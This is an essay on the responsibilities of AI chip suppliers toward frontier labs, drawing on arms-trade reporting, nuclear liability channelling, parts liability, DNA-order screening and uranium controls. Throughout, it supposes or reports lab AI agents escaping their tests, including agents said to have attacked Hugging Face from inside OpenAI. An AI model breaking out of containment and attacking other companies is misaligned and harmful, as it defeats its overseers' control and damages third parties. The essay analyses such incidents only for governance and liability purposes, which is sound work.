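The Arms Trade Treaty requires states to report arms exports and imports, but companies sell most compute without any equivalent report. Nvidia publishes its revenue by region for investors, but someone worried about a particular lab can learn very little from those figures.

A compute supplier could publish a short yearly report on how many of its largest customers it examined, what conditions it set, and how often and why it suspended or refused one. The OECD recommends that companies publish this kind of information about due diligence, with allowance for commercial secrets. It also suggests that a company that keeps a troubling customer explain why and what it is doing about the risk, which would be demanding for a supplier that prefers not to discuss its customers.

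Leaving out names won't protect labs much, because there are so few large buyers that an analyst could probably identify most of the frontier labs anyway. Delaying disclosure by a year would protect a lab's plans better, since the model is usually public by then. The labs also announce their largest deals themselves, so they care less about hiding who bought the chips than about hiding the price and the design of the cluster.

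The more likely failure is a report full of reassuring language, because the supplier chooses what to include. A count of "customer reviews completed" would look impressive even if no review had ever changed a sale. Refusals, suspensions and exceptions to the supplier's own rules are more informative. If a supplier reported none in a year when several labs lost control of their agents, readers could reasonably doubt that its reviews were working.

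### The same chips a year later

Suppose the supplier in the domestic sale did everything it could beforehand. It asked about containment, got an independent tester's report, and wrote a duty to disclose escapes into the contract. A year later, the lab's agents break into another company. Because the supplier sold the chips, it can only call the lab, withhold support and delay the next order, while the lab keeps using the 100,000 chips it bought. If the supplier had rented them out, it could have stopped the tests the same day.

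For a lab with a good record, being able to cut off rented compute matters little, and the supplier may sell outright. If a lab has already lost control of its agents more than once, the supplier should prefer to rent, or insist that someone independent can stop a dangerous run. The lab may dislike this, and a cloud company that depends on the lab's money may be slow to use its power. Even so, it makes little sense to give up the only quick remedy when the supplier expects to need one.

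The ordinary arms-trade checks are worth doing in the export sale, though they will mostly produce reasons for doubt. The ownership check leads to a state, and if that state breaks its end-use promise, the supplier can complain only to the state itself. Inspectors need the state's permission to count the chips, and a count won't show who is using them or for what.

Renting the state-linked buyer time in a data centre outside its territory would be safer. Egan and Heim prefer this kind of controlled access to a complete ban, partly because a ban would encourage China to rely on its own chips. Their preference is reasonable when the buyer's purpose appears innocent but might change later, because the supplier could monitor the amount of use and end access if the buyer's conduct gave it cause. But being able to end access doesn't justify serving an agency that already hunts dissidents, because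 people the agency found before the supplier did so would still be in prison.

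## Better models where an arms-trade norm fails

The arms trade has few rules for a lawful private company whose carelessness endangers strangers in its own country. Other industries have had to make such rules. Reactor makers sell to private power companies, parts makers sell to car factories, and DNA companies sell to university labs, and all of these customers can cause serious harm by accident. Compute suppliers need both kinds of rules that these industries have made, those on who pays after an accident and those on who may buy.

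### Reactor makers

If a faulty valve causes an accident at a nuclear power station, the company that made the valve will probably never pay the victims. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, a treaty among mostly European countries, only the plant's operator is liable to the public. Lawyers call this channelling, because it directs every claim to the operator. Victims don't have to prove that the operator was at fault.

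The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the treaty's official commentary, gives two main reasons for sparing suppliers. First, without channelling, the designer, the builder and every parts maker would each need insurance against the same accident. Insurers would struggle to provide this duplicate cover, and it would not benefit victims. Second, victims might wait years while these companies argued in court over whose work had failed. The commentary adds that the operator is in the best position to keep the plant safe.

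For the same reasons, an operator that has paid the victims usually can't recover the money from a supplier. The exceptions are that it may sue an individual who meant to cause the damage, though not that person's employer, and it may recover from a supplier that expressly accepted the risk in a contract.

Reactor makers do well on the three checks. The harm comes from the operator's own work and can happen without wrongdoing, it can reach anyone downwind, and the buyer is often a private company in the seller's own country. The treaty's rules for foreigners also roughly match Fletcher's reciprocity test. The treaty covers victims in countries without nuclear installations, because those countries impose no nuclear risk on anyone. If a country has reactors but stays outside the international liability treaties, its victims are covered only if its own law offers equivalent benefits.

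If AI law copied this model, OpenAI alone would answer to Hugging Face for the July attack, and its chip suppliers would owe nothing.

### A licence and an insurance policy

Channelling is fair to victims only if the operator can pay. The treaty therefore relies on a public authority to designate the operator, normally the plant's licence holder, and requires that operator to carry insurance or other financial security.

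American law reaches a similar result by making plant owners assume all liability to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how they pay. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country contributes up to $158 million, whoever caused it. With 95 reactors, the two sources together provide about $15.5 billion for one accident. No American accident has used up the private insurance. The largest claims so far, from Three Mile Island in 1979, came to about $71 million.

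The compensation money could still run out. The Fukushima accident of 2011 has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damage above that limit. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents.

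Frontier labs have nothing comparable. The laws on frontier developers require safety frameworks and incident reports, but not an operating licence or accident insurance. A shared fund would also be harder to build with so few labs. To match the reactors' $15 billion, five labs would each have to promise $3 billion. If a lab depends on investors for that money, they might refuse to provide it just after a disaster.

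Channelling would also direct victims' claims away from the richest company involved. Reactor makers aren't obviously wealthier than their customers, and one of the best known, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, so exempting it from liability is hard to justify on the ground that it couldn't pay.

American nuclear law has a compromise in which victims can't sue a supplier, but suppliers help fund their compensation. The United States belongs to an international convention under which all members contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds what one country's own compensation system covers. A 2007 law makes suppliers of nuclear equipment and services pay the American share, although the Energy Department was still working out the formula in February 2025. Compute suppliers could help fund compensation in the same way. A 1% levy on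 Nvidia's revenue, at that quarter's rate, would raise $15 billion in a little over three years.

### India's experiment

India's 2010 nuclear liability law let an operator that had compensated accident victims recover the money from a supplier whose equipment was defective, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*. Another section left open the possibility of claims under other laws. Suppliers' exposure was open-ended, and *SHANTI Act*, a note by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls it a key factor in foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter India.

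In December 2025 India replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which lets private companies run reactors. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract says so or the supplier meant to cause harm. CSIS's *Back in Play* welcomes the change because American firms can now compete for Indian orders. Rathore's *Shared Liability* (2026) objects that the old rule gave suppliers an important incentive to take safety seriously.

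Both may be right. Liability gave reactor suppliers a reason to be careful, and staying out of India was one way to do that. India saw their absence as a drawback because it wanted more electricity, but someone who thinks frontier AI is moving too fast might welcome hesitant chip suppliers. Nvidia could hardly abandon the United States the way reactor makers avoided India, because American customers provide most of its revenue.

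India still requires the nuclear operator to have a licence and insurance, which also matters to people who want to spare compute suppliers. Under draft rules of August 2026, a company would need approval in principle before negotiating with reactor suppliers, according to Business Standard's *Nuclear draft rules set safety norms for private operators*. A frontier lab needs no such approval to order chips. India's government could revoke a company's approval if, for example, the applicant had suppressed facts, according to Keshari (2026), *New nuclear rules well-structured and genius step forward*.

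India's caps on nuclear liability are a weakness. Operators of the largest plants are liable for at most 30 billion rupees, a few hundred million dollars and a tiny fraction of the damage from Fukushima. The caps also rise with the size of the reactor, but the damage depends on other things too, such as how many people live nearby (Oak and Budhwar, 2026, *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*). Chip count would be an equally poor basis for a lab's cap, since a modest test can do more damage than a huge training run.

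Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something like the missing licence, under which only developers that submit to government oversight could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. They would begin by notifying the government of each run, and might later have to submit a structured case that it was acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do. The supplier would then have a simple duty not to fill a large order from a lab without approval. Belfield doesn't discuss liability, so someone would still have to add the insurance.

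### Makers of parts

Where no special nuclear law applies, people injured by a defective part can often sue the company that made it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the limits of this liability in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A company that sells a part is liable if the part was defective and caused harm. It is also liable if it was substantially involved in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused harm. It isn't liable merely because somebody built a dangerous product around a sound part.

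DuPont benefited from this rule in the 1990s. A small Texas company, Vitek, had used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants, which broke up and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. DuPont had told Vitek that it didn't make Teflon for medical use, and a federal appeals court ruled in DuPont's favour in 1996. Teflon was good for many purposes, and a company that sells a general-purpose material can't become an expert in everything its customers make.

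An AI chip that calculates correctly is a sound part in the same sense, so the rule protects a company that only ships chips. But Nvidia also sends engineers to the labs. According to the Institute's commentary, a company takes a substantial part in integration if, for example, it helps modify the product's design to fit its component. Technical advice about the component isn't enough by itself.

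The protection is therefore stronger than Huang's remark about the "insane" number of engineers might suggest. An engineer who helps a lab train its model 20% faster works closely with the customer, but that work doesn't cause a leak in a test system. If the same engineer helps design the test system and agents escape through a flaw in that design, the supplier is at risk of liability. Most joint engineering falls somewhere between these cases, and a court would have to examine what the supplier's staff did.

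The rule easily passes the check on buyers, since most parts makers sell to private manufacturers at home. It protects bystanders as well as customers. It fits less well with how the harm arises, because product liability mainly covers goods that a company has put on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, and courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. A victim of a lab accident would more likely sue for negligence. The rule is still a useful guide to when a supplier has become part of the project.

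It also discourages suppliers from inspecting labs' safeguards. A cautious lawyer would tell a chip company to keep its engineers away from the lab's test systems and leave containment to the customer, but the company can't judge whether a lab is careful without looking. A legislature could remove this conflict by providing that inspecting a lab's safeguards, or stopping a dangerous run, doesn't count as taking part in the design, though designing the safeguards still would.

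### DNA made to order

A company that makes DNA knows exactly what it has been asked for because the customer sends the sequence. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare each order with the genes of dangerous microbes and toxins before making it. Their software checks both the DNA and the proteins the DNA encodes. An expert reviews any worrying match, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also checks who the customer is and, for a dangerous sequence, asks what the work is for. It can then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities.

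Customers can sometimes get around these checks. In 2023 a team at MIT sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 supplied the fragments. A customer can also split an order between companies, much as a lab could split its computing between cloud providers.

DNA companies resemble compute suppliers on two of the checks, because their customers are mostly lawful laboratories and an epidemic could reach anyone. The comparison is more mixed on how the harm arises. Screening is mainly meant to stop people who want to make a weapon, but a respectable scientist can create a dangerous virus for research and let it escape. By 2018 a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Nobody doubted who the buyers were or that their purpose was scientific. People argued about whether anyone should do such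 work, which can't be decided by checking a buyer's identity.

Chip sellers can't screen orders the way DNA companies screen sequences, because the 100,000 chips for a careful lab are identical to those for a reckless one. Whatever makes a project dangerous comes later, in the training data, the software and the tests. A cloud company can learn a little more by monitoring how its chips are used. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to fool it. Even with perfect accuracy, the company would learn only that a customer was training AI, not whether the project was dangerous.

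*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI companies, which could screen for malicious use, to DNA companies, which refuse orders for known pathogens. The comparison seems to fit AI companies because a user who asks a model for help with a virus has to say something about the virus, which gives the company a request it can screen.

A chip supplier can still copy the second stage of DNA screening, when the company asks a customer to explain a worrying order before filling it. Scientists who plan dangerous work often need approval from their institution's biosafety committee, and a DNA company can ask to see that approval. A compute supplier could likewise ask an AI lab to show that an outside body has approved the lab's training and testing plans.

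### Enriched uranium

Hendrycks and his co-authors make a stricter comparison for the chips themselves, aiming to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hatz's review shows that nuclear comparisons can be useful without being close, but this one is a proposal to copy a particular system of control, so the details of the comparison matter.

Their case begins with the similarities between chips and uranium. Both are difficult and expensive to produce. More uranium allows a larger bomb, and more compute allows a more capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count, unlike ideas or data. Belfield adds that the chip industry is easier to supervise in one respect, because only one to three companies carry out many of the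 steps in making AI chips, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each item that the main group of nuclear exporters controls.

Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers to obtain a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, sealed cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would verify the destruction of old chips. The chips could also report roughly where they were and stop working in the wrong country.

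The main purpose of treating chips like uranium is to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. The comparison therefore doesn't imply that Nvidia should refuse to supply a frontier lab, any more than a fuel company should refuse to supply a power station. It has one advantage over the arms treaty, because American controls on enriched uranium also apply within the country. A private power company needs a licence to possess its fuel, so a similar law for chips would cover Nvidia's sales to American labs.

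Critics reasonably reply that chips have far more ordinary uses than enriched uranium. Most enriched uranium is used to generate electricity, and officials can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Hospitals, film studios and weather services use chips directly for many kinds of work, so officials who want to know how chips are used must monitor the users. A system strict enough to catch every dangerous use would intrude on many harmless ones and give whoever ran it enormous power.

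As with customer checks, a high threshold would answer much of this objection, but officials would have to keep revising it. Nuclear inspectors use fixed amounts, such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as a guide to how much material a country might need for a bomb, but there is no such figure for a dangerous AI model.

Uranium's enrichment level also gives inspectors evidence of what its owner plans to do with it. Ordinary reactor fuel contains about 3% to 5% of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons usually need around 90%. Inspecting an AI chip gives no similar evidence, because the same chip can train a hacking model or predict storms.

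Nuclear material is easier to detect than chips, though people exaggerate the difference. Radiation helps inspectors measure nuclear material and find traces of it, but a smuggler can hide enriched uranium behind modest shielding. A chip in a warehouse gives off nothing. Once installed, 100,000 chips that use 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts, and an operator can't hide that from the power company. But Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, and that no published study shows how often monitoring power use would raise a false alarm.

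Chips that measure their own work might eventually help. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A supplier that started now would wait five and a half to eight years, and more countries may learn to make advanced chips in that time.

The defensible part of the uranium model for a supplier is a duty to account for its chips by recording who bought them, reporting large transfers and refusing unlicensed buyers once licences exist. That duty concerns who holds the chips, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI was entitled to its compute.

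### Who should pay for a lab's accident?

The models disagree most plainly about accidents that are partly the supplier's fault. Suppose that a lab's agents escape from a test and do $20 billion of damage to other companies, and that the lab can pay only $5 billion. Whether the supplier owes anything depends on why they escaped and which law applies:

| Cause of the escape | Nuclear channelling | American parts rule | India's 2010 law |
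|---|---|---|---|
| The lab configured the test wrongly | Supplier owes nothing | Supplier owes nothing | Supplier owes nothing |
| A security feature in the chip failed | Supplier owes nothing unless its contract says so | Supplier is liable to the victims | Lab can recover what it paid from the supplier |
| The supplier's engineers helped to design the faulty test | Supplier owes nothing unless its contract says so | Supplier is probably liable to the victims | Lab can recover what it paid if the service was sub-standard |

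Under channelling, the victims are $15 billion short in every case. India's old right of recovery wouldn't help them much either, because it belonged to the operator. Only the parts rule gives them access to the supplier's money, so it is fairer while labs are unlicensed and uninsured. A supplier that wants the reactor makers' immunity should first support licences and compulsory insurance for its customers.

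The exception for contracts is less useful to a lab than to a power company. A power company choosing between several reactor makers can insist that the one it picks accept some of the risk, but a lab that has waited months for chips lacks the bargaining power to demand this of its supplier.

The first row leaves out a supplier that knew the lab was careless. Its chips worked and its engineers designed nothing, but it kept delivering after a series of escapes. Under the older American doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone can be liable for lending a car to a driver they know to be dangerous, and courts have sometimes applied the doctrine to sellers. It fits such a supplier better than product liability does, and it is close to Kadish's argument about the father who hands over his car keys. Channelling would abolish these claims too, so a law that adopted it should keep an exception for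 suppliers that knowingly equip a reckless lab.

No payment can make up for the worst accidents. The licence and the outside approval matter more for those, because they apply before the lab switches on the chips.
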